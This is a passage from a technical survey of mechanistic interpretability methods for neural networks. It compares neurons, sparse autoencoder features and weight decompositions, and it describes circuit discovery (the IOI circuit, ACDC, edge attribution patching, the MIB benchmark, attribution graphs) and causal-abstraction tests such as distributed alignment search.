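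The features may still be real in a looser sense, since people can often recognise what they respond to. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested how strong this evidence is. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of the Pythia language models (70 million to 7 billion parameters) and of copies with random weights. The random copies have learned nothing, so their features cannot reflect a learned computation.

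For each SAE, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 randomly chosen features. It then used each description to judge whether the right tokens were marked in new examples. In the smallest models, the random copies scored lower than the trained network, but the gap narrowed with size, and in the largest model the scores overlapped. Scores were close to chance in a control that gave each token fresh random noise as its starting vector.

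Heap and colleagues did find that features in the trained network's later layers were less tied to particular tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Features from the random copies mostly stayed tied to one token or a few. One possible reason for their high scores is that text is already sparse, since most words are absent from most passages, and random layers may preserve this structure. An SAE could then describe that structure correctly. A good description of a feature is therefore not evidence that the network learned the feature in training or uses it.

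One response is to give the autoencoder causal information. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition (CODEC)*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues apply SAEs to each hidden neuron's contribution to the output instead of its activation, so a highly active neuron that doesn't affect the output would count for little. In image classifiers, they found that contributions became sparser in later layers, and that intervening on the resulting groups of contributions gave better control over the output. This addresses the objection that SAEs ignore later layers, but it doesn't obviously solve the poodle problem, because a sparse description of contributions can also merge things that the network keeps separate.

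### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

The features of an SAE or transcoder belong to a second network trained to imitate the one being studied. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, argue that this makes it hard to relate the features to the weights that do the computing, to edit those weights without unexpected results, or to predict what the network will do on unfamiliar inputs. They instead divide the weights themselves into pieces. They reason that a network uses only some of its weights on any one input, and that weights it repeatedly uses together probably belong to the same mechanism.

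The earliest method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition, split a network into components that were each as large as the whole network, which took a great deal of memory. It also required the analyst to guess how many components were active on each input, and it estimated their importance with gradients, which can be badly wrong. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, introduced a method (SPD) that avoids all three problems. It works as follows:

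1. Write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents, W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + …. Each subcomponent reads from one direction, V, and writes to one direction, U. There can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition.
2. For each subcomponent c, train a small function that predicts its causal importance g_c(x) on the input x. A value of 1 means that the network needs the subcomponent on that input, and 0 means that the network can do without it.
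3. Multiply each subcomponent by a random number between g_c(x) and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays as it is, one with 0.3 keeps at least 30% of its strength, and one with 0 may keep any amount or none.
4. Run the network with these altered weights and compare its output with the original.

One loss penalises any change in the output, and another penalises the importance that the functions assign to subcomponents. The functions could minimise the first loss alone by treating every subcomponent as essential, so that none is ever ablated, and the second alone by treating them all as unimportant. Together, the two losses favour dividing the weights so that the network needs as few subcomponents as possible on each input. A further loss keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights.

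The random amounts in step 3 make the test stricter than deleting everything that the functions mark as unimportant. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Deleting both leaves the output unchanged, so a method that only deleted them together could mark both as unimportant. Random ablation will often reduce one more than the other, which changes the output, so the functions have to mark both as important.

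The same feature of the method discourages splitting. Suppose the method split a general "dog" mechanism into dozens of narrow subcomponents, one for each breed, and marked only "poodle" as important on a text about poodles. The other breeds' subcomponents would still be partly on. Because they read from similar directions, they would add unwanted amounts to the output and make the reconstruction poor.

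The method recovered the known mechanisms of every small artificial network it was tested on, including two that the earlier method could barely handle.

Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD; Bushnaq et al., 2026) is the first of these methods to decompose a full language model. Random sampling may miss the few combinations of ablations that do the most damage, so VPD also uses gradients to search for them and trains the subcomponents to withstand them.

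The other addition is a penalty on how often a subcomponent is important. In SPD, separating two unrelated mechanisms that fit into one subcomponent sometimes did not lower the loss. If that subcomponent is fully important on n tokens in a batch, the new penalty is proportional to n · log₂(1 + n), which is about 25.4 for 8 tokens. Splitting the subcomponent in two, with each half important on 4 of the tokens, reduces the total to about 18.6. The ordinary importance penalty would be 8 in both cases.

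Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on ordinary text. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, and an average of 205 had any causal importance at a given token position. The original model's loss, which measures its errors in predicting the next token, was 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with all the subcomponents and 2.94 with only those that had some importance on each token. The original model had reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the decomposition leaves out much of what the model learned late in training, which may include its subtler abilities.

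The subcomponents also withstood a short search for harmful ablations but not a longer one. The KL divergence of the ablated model's predictions from the original ones, which is 0 when the two are identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 25.3 after 160. So the decomposition doesn't meet the strict requirement that every combination of unimportant subcomponents be removable, although typical combinations are. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think complete robustness would be desirable, but it remains unclear how robust a decomposition should be.

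In their comparison with transcoders, VPD reconstructed the model's behaviour better for a given number of active units when each method used its usual training objective. This advantage disappeared when they trained all the methods on the same objectives, although VPD still did better when the test differed from the training objective. They found VPD's units about as easy to interpret as those of ordinary transcoders, but only when they ignored importance values below 0.1.

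The evidence on splitting is clearer. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents eightfold, VPD still used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them. (This count uses a different cut-off from the figure of about 10,000 above.) By contrast, the number of features that transcoders used grew roughly in proportion to the size of their dictionaries.

VPD also found units that span several attention heads. One head in the model's second layer directs most of its attention to the previous token, but VPD attributed this behaviour to a pair of subcomponents that both extend over several heads. One is in the query weights and the other in the key weights (the two sets of weights that determine where a head attends). Ablating the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating most other query subcomponents had very little effect. Removing the pair's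 contribution eliminated previous-token attention in every head that had shown it. Analysing each head separately would have identified several partial previous-token heads instead of one mechanism.

### Neurons again

Some researchers began to doubt that neurons needed replacing. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a language model as SAEs do. In October 2026 Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argued that he and others had misread the original evidence for superposition. He attributed the tangled neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 to flaws in the architecture and to weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same data and model size, he judged 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret.

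Cammarata thinks most of the remaining cases come from neurons extending a job to related ones. For example, a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". Each neuron has two poles, the positive and negative signs of its activation. In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job. He acknowledges that this figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single job.

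Goodfire followed the essay with a more systematic study in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has roughly 500 times as many parameters as the model that VPD decomposed. It is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The study had three parts:

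- **Sparsity.** On each token, the researchers kept the most strongly active 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts and zeroed the other 92.2%. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.
- **Roles.** They traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later neurons used its output, and grouped the results by computational role. Most neurons had a single role, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect.
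- **Prediction.** AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron or was random text. It could also predict strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the damage that could be undone. Text written from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

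The repair of ablation damage is the most informative of these results, because it inserts the predicted activations into the network and measures the effect. The detection score is a weaker test, since a rough description may be enough to reject random text. The sparsity result relies on zeroing neurons, which measures how much a model depends on them being active, as Yavuz's experiments on capital cities showed. Some of the strongly active neurons may contribute a nearly constant amount and carry little information about the particular token.

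A neuron can also look more coherent when we study what it adds to the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that is active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron adds the token "John", but an automated description of when it is active did not mention the name. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This suggests that some apparent polysemanticity came from describing neurons by what activates them rather than by their effects.

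Some critics think such findings reveal little about how far researchers are from understanding a whole model. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's October essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, also responding to the essay, said that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. The measurements in the November study partly answer Potts's objection, but Hilton's is harder to answer because a description of every neuron would still not explain how they work together.

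This is harder in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within Goodfire's 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, and the number of possible pairs among them rose more than 400-fold. Most pairs may hardly interact, but an analyst still has to find the ones that do.

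The same group also questioned the 7.8% figure. Goodfire left one expert untouched, the one that processes every token. With that expert included, inneratom-ai calculated that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if one ranks all the neurons together. Both figures are consistent with the claim that the model is sparse, but they suggest that a sparsity percentage from one mixture-of-experts model is a poor guide to others.

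A neuron might also do one job on ordinary text and another on a jailbreak, or copy a quantity on familiar inputs but not on others. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that descriptions of neurons are most valuable if they predict what a model does in unfamiliar situations, and asks for tests on jailbreaks, nonsense text and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt.

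The right unit for explaining a behaviour may be a group of neurons, even when each neuron is easy to describe. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. They conclude that the fact is distributed across neurons but still interpretable. An explanation of how the model recalls the fact would need to cover what each neuron contributes and how the contributions combine.

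Superposition may exist, but not in the neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a transformer needs compression much more in the residual stream, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Linsefors, a co-author of the VPD paper, also points out that VPD found fewer MLP subcomponents in use than there were MLP neurons. The model has 12,288 MLP neurons, and the whole decomposition, including attention, used only about 10,000 subcomponents. But the decomposition doesn't fully reproduce the model, so the count leaves out the mechanisms it misses.

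If Linsefors is right, neurons may be good units for the MLPs while researchers still need learned features or directions for the residual stream. Researchers can also search the residual stream for a subspace that acts as a variable in a proposed algorithm, so the choice of unit then depends on that algorithm.

### How the units compare

| | Neurons | SAE and transcoder features | Weight subcomponents (VPD) |
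|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | The architecture fixes them, but how many roles each one has depends on the analyst's thresholds | They change with the size of the dictionary | The number in use stays nearly the same when more are available |
| Cost | No extra training, though describing them all takes many experiments | A separate dictionary for each layer, or one large one across layers | Training on the whole model, with repeated searches for harmful ablations |
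| Completeness | They account for the whole output of each MLP but not for attention | They leave a reconstruction error, and small dictionaries miss features | They cover attention and MLPs, but keeping only the important ones raises the loss from 2.71 to 2.94 |
| Causal tests in the definition | None, so researchers have to run them afterwards | None in the standard objective | Random and adversarial ablations during training |

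A practical advantage of neurons is that they need no training or labelled examples of their own. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons could steer a model about as well as trained methods. The neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, so someone with labelled data who only wants a detector may have little reason to use them.

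Uniqueness is harder to judge from the evidence so far. A stable number of subcomponents is a good sign, but two runs of VPD could each use 7,000 subcomponents and still divide the weights differently. Neurons are fixed units, but that doesn't guarantee a unique explanation, because two analysts can study the same neuron and disagree about whether "Titanic" and "sea voyages" are one role or two.

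VPD has the strongest causal basis of the three, since it counts a subcomponent as important only if the network fails without it. Like zero ablation, though, it also counts contributions that are the same on every input. The two subcomponents behind the previous-token behaviour, for example, were causally important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, so their importance scores reveal almost nothing about how one prompt differs from another. Finding which subcomponents carry information about those differences would require resample ablation.

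## Assembling components into circuits

Patching one component at a time identifies the components that matter for a behaviour. A circuit also includes the connections between them, showing what each component receives, how it transforms that input and where it sends the result. Researchers then have to check that the components together reproduce the behaviour.

### The indirect object identification circuit

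The most studied circuit in a language model performs indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. The task is to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to" with the correct name, "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) investigates how the model does this. A simple algorithm could solve the task by finding the names, discarding any that appears twice, and outputting the one that is left. On 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

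They attributed most of the work to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes:

| Class of heads | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token | At "and", record that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", attend to the first one and note its position |
| Induction | Do the same job using the record left by the previous token heads |
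| S-inhibition (4 heads) | At the end of the prompt, steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover (3 heads) | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover (2 heads) | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover (8 heads) | Take over the copying if the name movers are ablated |

The first three classes, which detect the repeated name, contain the other nine heads.

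Ordinary patching could not have revealed how these heads connect, because changing one head affects everything after it. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which measures how one head, h, affects a chosen receiver, R:

1. Run the model on an IOI prompt and on a version with three unrelated names, and save the activations.
2. Run the IOI prompt again with h's output taken from the other version, holding every other attention head at its original value. The change can now reach R only through the residual stream and the MLPs. Save the input that R gets.
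3. Run the IOI prompt once more, give R that altered input, and let everything after R compute as usual. Measure the change in the logit difference.

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. Patching the paths from three late heads to the logits sharply lowered the logit difference, and patching the paths from two others raised it. The first three heads, which the team called name movers, placed an average attention weight of 0.59 on the right name. When the team calculated what each of these heads would write if it attended only to a given name, that name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

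A head's queries and keys determine where it attends, and its values are the content it copies. Path patching into the name movers' queries identified four more heads. Patching these heads made the name movers attend more to "John", so Wang and colleagues called them S-inhibition heads (S for the subject of the sentence). Path patching into the values of these four heads traced their input to the heads that detect repetition.

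They also tested what information passes along this last connection. Altering only the position information from the repetition-detecting heads produced at least 88% of the drop in logit difference caused by patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of the effect of that patching. The repetition-detecting heads therefore mostly pass on where the repeated name is, with very little information about which name it is.

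If the model relies on detecting repetition, repeating the right name should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the share of prompts on which the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one rose from 0.7% to 23%. When they added another mention of "John" instead, the share was 0.4%. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

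### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let M be the whole model and C the circuit. F(C) is the average logit difference when every head outside C is replaced with its average activation on prompts with three unrelated names. C∖K is C without the components in K.

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every subset K of the circuit. The circuit and the model should respond alike to the same damage.
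- **Minimality:** for every component v in the circuit, there is some set K of other circuit components for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. Every component should matter in at least one situation.

Faithfulness is the special case of completeness in which K is empty. A circuit can be faithful without being complete if the model has redundant parts. For example (adapted from Wang and colleagues), suppose a model contains two identical chains of components, C₁ and C₂, either of which can produce the answer alone, and an unrelated component U.

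| Proposed circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ | Yes | No | Yes |
| C₁ and C₂ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C₁, C₂ and U | Yes | Yes | No |

C₁ fails the completeness test when K is C₁ itself. Removing C₁ leaves nothing of the circuit, but the model still answers correctly using C₂. The minimality test allows other components to be removed first because, in cases like this, damaging C₁ has no effect until C₂ has been removed.

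The 26-head circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.46, so it kept 87% of the model's logit difference. It also passed the minimality test, although some heads contributed only about 1%. Completeness was harder to check, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads produced only small gaps. But when Wang and colleagues built subsets one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's logit difference.

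A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1. It was the better explanation judged by faithfulness alone, but removing random subsets of components was enough to show that it was incomplete.

### What later work changed

The circuit includes only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs intact in their tests, and when they ablated all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. Miller and colleagues later showed that the 87% figure depends on the type of ablation. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed that the circuit fails systematically on some harmless inputs, and Franco and colleagues (2026) found that the circuits for individual IOI prompts fall into several families (both described in Makou and colleagues). Similar IOI circuits also appeared in Pythia models of different sizes, so the result was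 not specific to GPT-2 small.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) showed in *Slaying the Hydra* that the usual scores wrongly rank the name movers below their backups. Breaking the name movers had an effect of only 0.14, because the backups compensated for them, while breaking the backups had an effect of 0.74. They then averaged over many experiments in which they broke sets of heads and held some later heads at their original values, so that those heads could not compensate. This gave the name movers a score of 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

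### Searching for circuits automatically

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a great deal of work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC. A researcher first chooses a set of prompts, a corrupted partner for each, the units to connect and a threshold τ. The algorithm then works as follows:

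1. Start with the full graph of connections and visit the components in order from the output back to the input.
2. At each component, take one incoming connection and replace what it carries with its value from the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how much this increases the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the remaining graph.
4. If the increase is less than τ, delete the connection permanently. Otherwise restore it.
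5. Repeat for every incoming connection of every remaining component.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on GPT-2 small's ability to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections. Earlier researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and the 68 covered all five types of component in that earlier analysis.

ACDC is a greedy algorithm, so it never reconsiders a deletion. If two connections are redundant, deleting the first has no effect, so ACDC removes it and then has to keep the second. Which one it keeps depends on the search order. ACDC also applies the threshold τ to each deletion separately, so thousands of deletions with effects just below τ could add up to a large change.

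The choice of metric also affects which components ACDC finds. When Conmy and colleagues had ACDC preserve the logit difference on the IOI task, it missed the negative name movers, because removing them increases that difference. When they used KL divergence instead, ACDC found these heads only at very low thresholds.

To avoid a separate test for every connection, edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the gradient estimate described earlier to connections. Because the residual stream is a sum, the output of component u enters the input of a later component v as one added term. The effect of corrupting the connection between them is therefore approximately

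score(u → v) = (u(x′) − u(x)) · ∂m/∂(input of v)

where x is the original prompt, x′ the corrupted one and m the metric. A refinement, EAP-IG, adds the gradient averaging described earlier. Other methods learn a mask. They give each connection an adjustable strength between 0 and 1, and train the strengths to preserve the model's behaviour with as few connections as possible.

### Why exact search is out of reach

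Testing whether one circuit is faithful takes little compute, but finding the smallest faithful circuit by exhaustive search can mean testing all 2ⁿ subsets of n components. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that many such searches are intractable even for simple MLPs. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time. Many of the problems stay hard under various limits on the network or the circuit, and many are also hard to solve approximately.

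Some weaker questions are easy to answer. If we add components one at a time, starting from an empty circuit that fails and ending with the full model, which works, the circuit must go from failing to working at some step. A binary search can find such a step in about 15 tests for 32,000 connections. The resulting circuit works but fails without the last component added, although it may contain thousands of others that it doesn't need.

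These are worst-case results, and trained networks may be easier to search. But researchers cannot assume that a fast method has come close to the smallest circuit. When ACDC or EAP returns 68 connections, they can test whether those connections are sufficient, but usually cannot tell whether 40 would have been enough. In practice, they have to compare search methods by testing the circuits each method finds.

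### Comparing methods on a benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark for such comparisons, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its circuit track covers four language models and four kinds of task: IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. They define faithfulness as a ratio:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with every component patched from a corrupted prompt. A circuit with f = 1 matches the full model. Each method must supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and receives two scores. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against size, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and lower is better.

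In the original comparison, a version of EAP-IG did best on average. Exact patching of each connection was not reliably better than its approximations. On the IOI task, exact patching had a CPR of 2.30 in GPT-2 small, where EAP-IG had 1.85, but in the Qwen model it had 1.21 and EAP-IG had 1.63. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because they could only run exact patching on fewer examples, and because measuring connections separately may not predict the effect of removing many together. They also trained a model to contain a known IOI circuit. The best variant of EAP-IG scored 0.81 at identifying the circuit's connections, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, while exact patching scored 0.28.

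In a competition later that year, one team raised the CPR for IOI in GPT-2 small to 2.43 by averaging the scores of four methods (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). Another team discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of prompts. This method achieved some of the best CMD scores, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 it scored 0.45, much worse than plain EAP's 0.09.

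*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya et al., September 2026) describes MAttr, a method that learns a ranking of components. At each training step, MAttr picks a random circuit size, keeps mostly the top-ranked components up to that size, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the model's original answer. Its reported average CPR on the official leaderboard was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

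A score of 5.6 is hard to interpret as accuracy, because circuits that matched the model at every size would score 1. Circuits can score higher by leaving out components that normally suppress the right answer, which makes the circuits favour it more strongly than the model does. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also acknowledge that most of the area under the curve comes from large circuits, so a random ranking gets about 0.25 just from the step between half the model and all of it. They extended the benchmark to neurons and SAE features and added a measure that gives small circuits more weight.

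Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared MAttr with their own method, JuntaLearner, which searches for sets of components that have a large effect when broken together. On the benchmark's public test data, CMD averages about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for MAttr. So although MAttr had the highest CPR, its circuits behaved much less like the original model than JuntaLearner's did.

They also ran tests on five tasks in each of three models, measuring necessity and specificity as well as faithfulness. Necessity is the share of performance lost when the circuit is broken, and specificity is necessity minus the damage that breaking the circuit does to other tasks. All the averages below favour methods whose small circuits already do well.

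| Method | Necessity | Faithfulness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching of single heads | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

Accounting for interactions gave only slightly better results than exact single-head patching, but was four to seven times faster in the largest model. The differences in specificity are larger. A circuit can reproduce a behaviour well even if it consists largely of components that the model uses for everything.

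Faithfulness scores also depend on which connections researchers keep when they test a circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, including those the search rejected. Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

### Attribution graphs

The circuits so far consist of whole heads and MLPs, which may each do several jobs. Researchers at Anthropic instead trace connections between features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, first build a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder takes the place of the MLPs. In an 18-layer test model, the largest replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. (They left out prompts that the original got wrong or found very easy.)

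To study one prompt, they correct the replacement model in two ways. They add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original MLP's, and they fix the attention patterns at the values they had in the original run, along with the rescaling factors. The corrected model then reproduces the original's activations and output exactly on that prompt. With these parts fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is linear:

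effect of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

The input to each feature is the sum of these effects, including those from the error terms. An attribution graph shows the features as nodes and the effects as connections. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses 20% of the behaviour explained, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections can remain. Researchers then group related features by hand.

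The evidence that the graph is right comes from interventions in the original model, not from the exact match, which the error terms guarantee. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained a path from "Dallas" features through "Texas" features to "Austin", and a more direct path from "Dallas" to the answer. Suppressing the "Dallas" features in the original model weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

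Some of these checks are uninformative. The method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer automatically agree with the graph. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output.

Lindsey and colleagues judge that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. One reason is that the graphs include error terms, which nobody can interpret. Another is that the method holds attention patterns fixed, so the graphs don't explain why the model attends where it does. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend, so an attribution graph would miss the central step.

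Anthropic released tools for producing the graphs on open models. According to Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, five organisations including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI worked together to replicate and extend the results.

### Training models to have smaller circuits

Another approach is to train a model whose circuits are easier to find. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero throughout training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed as much of the model as they could while leaving it able to do the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

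One task was to close quoted text in Python code with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit used one neuron to detect quotation marks and another to tell single marks from double ones. An attention head then copied the type of mark to the end of the text. Every step was a connection between individual units, so this circuit is more detailed than the IOI circuit.

The sparse models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. At a fixed size, making the weights sparser made the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Larger models eased this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A sparse model's circuits also don't explain an existing ordinary model. Gao and colleagues tried to link the two by training a sparse model together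 with maps between its activations and the existing model's, but the results were preliminary.

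## Testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm

A circuit shows which components matter and how they connect, but researchers still have to work out what the components compute. They can propose a simple algorithm that could solve the task and test whether the network follows it. Because different algorithms can give the same answers, the test has to check the intermediate steps.

Causal abstraction is the theory behind such tests. It treats both the algorithm and the network as causal models, so an experimenter can intervene on either one. In simplified notation, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the central condition as

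τ(N under intervention i) = A under intervention ω(i)

N is the network and A is the algorithm. The function τ translates the network's activations into values for the algorithm's variables, and ω translates an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The condition requires that intervening on the network and then translating the resulting activations gives the same values as making the matching intervention on the algorithm.

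In the simplest case, each variable in the algorithm has its own group of neurons. Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. In their hand-built network, two neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁) for the first pair (x₁, x₂). Both are zero if the objects match, and exactly one is positive if they differ. The two neurons therefore represent the variable "the first pair matches" together, but neither does alone.

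### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention sets a variable to the value it would have on a different input. In a network, this is called activation patching. An experimenter can use the proposed algorithm to predict the effect of each patch, then check whether the output changes as predicted and not only whether it changes.

Suppose a model must classify whether a price lies within a range. A natural algorithm computes two yes/no variables, "above the lower bound" and "below the upper bound", and outputs yes only if both are yes.

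| | Question | Above the lower bound | Below the upper bound | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Does an item costing 7 lie between 5 and 10? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Source | Does an item costing 6 lie between 8 and 12? | No | Yes | No |

Copying "above the lower bound" from the source to the base should change the answer to no, because that variable is no on the source prompt. Copying "below the upper bound" should leave the answer as yes, because that variable is yes on both prompts. To test the network, an experimenter patches the activations thought to carry each variable and compares the network's answers with these predictions.

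These two results would be weak evidence on their own. A patch to an irrelevant part of the network would also leave the answer as yes, and a patch that copied the source's final answer would also change it to no. A better test uses a base prompt about whether a price of 12 is between 5 and 10. The price is above the lower bound but not below the upper one, so the answer is no, as it is for the source. Copying "below the upper bound" from the source should change the answer to yes, whereas an irrelevant patch or a copied final answer would leave it as no.

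Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. An IIA of 100% means that the algorithm predicts the network's answer on every intervention tested. What counts as a low score depends on the mix of tests. If half the predicted answers are yes and half are no, a network that answered at random would score about 50%. If the algorithm predicts a changed answer in every test, an intervention that never changes the network's answer scores 0%.

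### Searching for the variables

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own group of neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a subspace of the activations that behaves like a chosen variable. When Geiger and colleagues trained a network on hierarchical equality, they could not match the two-step algorithm to groups of neurons, but they could match it after rotating the activation space using a rotation found with DAS.

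Let r_base and r_source be the activations at one location on the two inputs. DAS computes

r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_source

The rows of Q are unit vectors at right angles to each other, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Multiplying a vector by QᵀQ keeps only the part in the subspace the rows span. The formula therefore takes that part from the source and everything else from the base.

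The two neurons from the earlier example, a₁ = s + t and a₂ = s − t, show why this can succeed where patching neurons fails. Let s = 1 and t = 1 on the base input, so the activations are (2, 0), and let s = 3 and t = −1 on the source, so they are (2, 4). Copying the first neuron changes nothing, because it has the value 2 both times. Now let Q have the single row (1, 1)/√2. The parts of the two vectors along this direction are (1, 1) and (3, 3), so

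r_new = (2, 0) − (1, 1) + (3, 3) = (4, 2)

These activations correspond to s = 3 and t = 1. The patch has copied s and left t alone.

DAS learns Q as follows:

1. The researcher chooses an algorithm, one of its variables, a location in the network and the number of dimensions to search for.
2. For many pairs of base and source inputs, the algorithm supplies the answer y that should follow from copying the variable.
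3. The network processes each base input with the patch in place. The loss is −Σ log p(y | base input, patch), which is small when the network gives a high probability to the predicted answers.
4. Gradient descent adjusts Q to reduce the loss. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. The researcher measures IIA on pairs that the search did not use.

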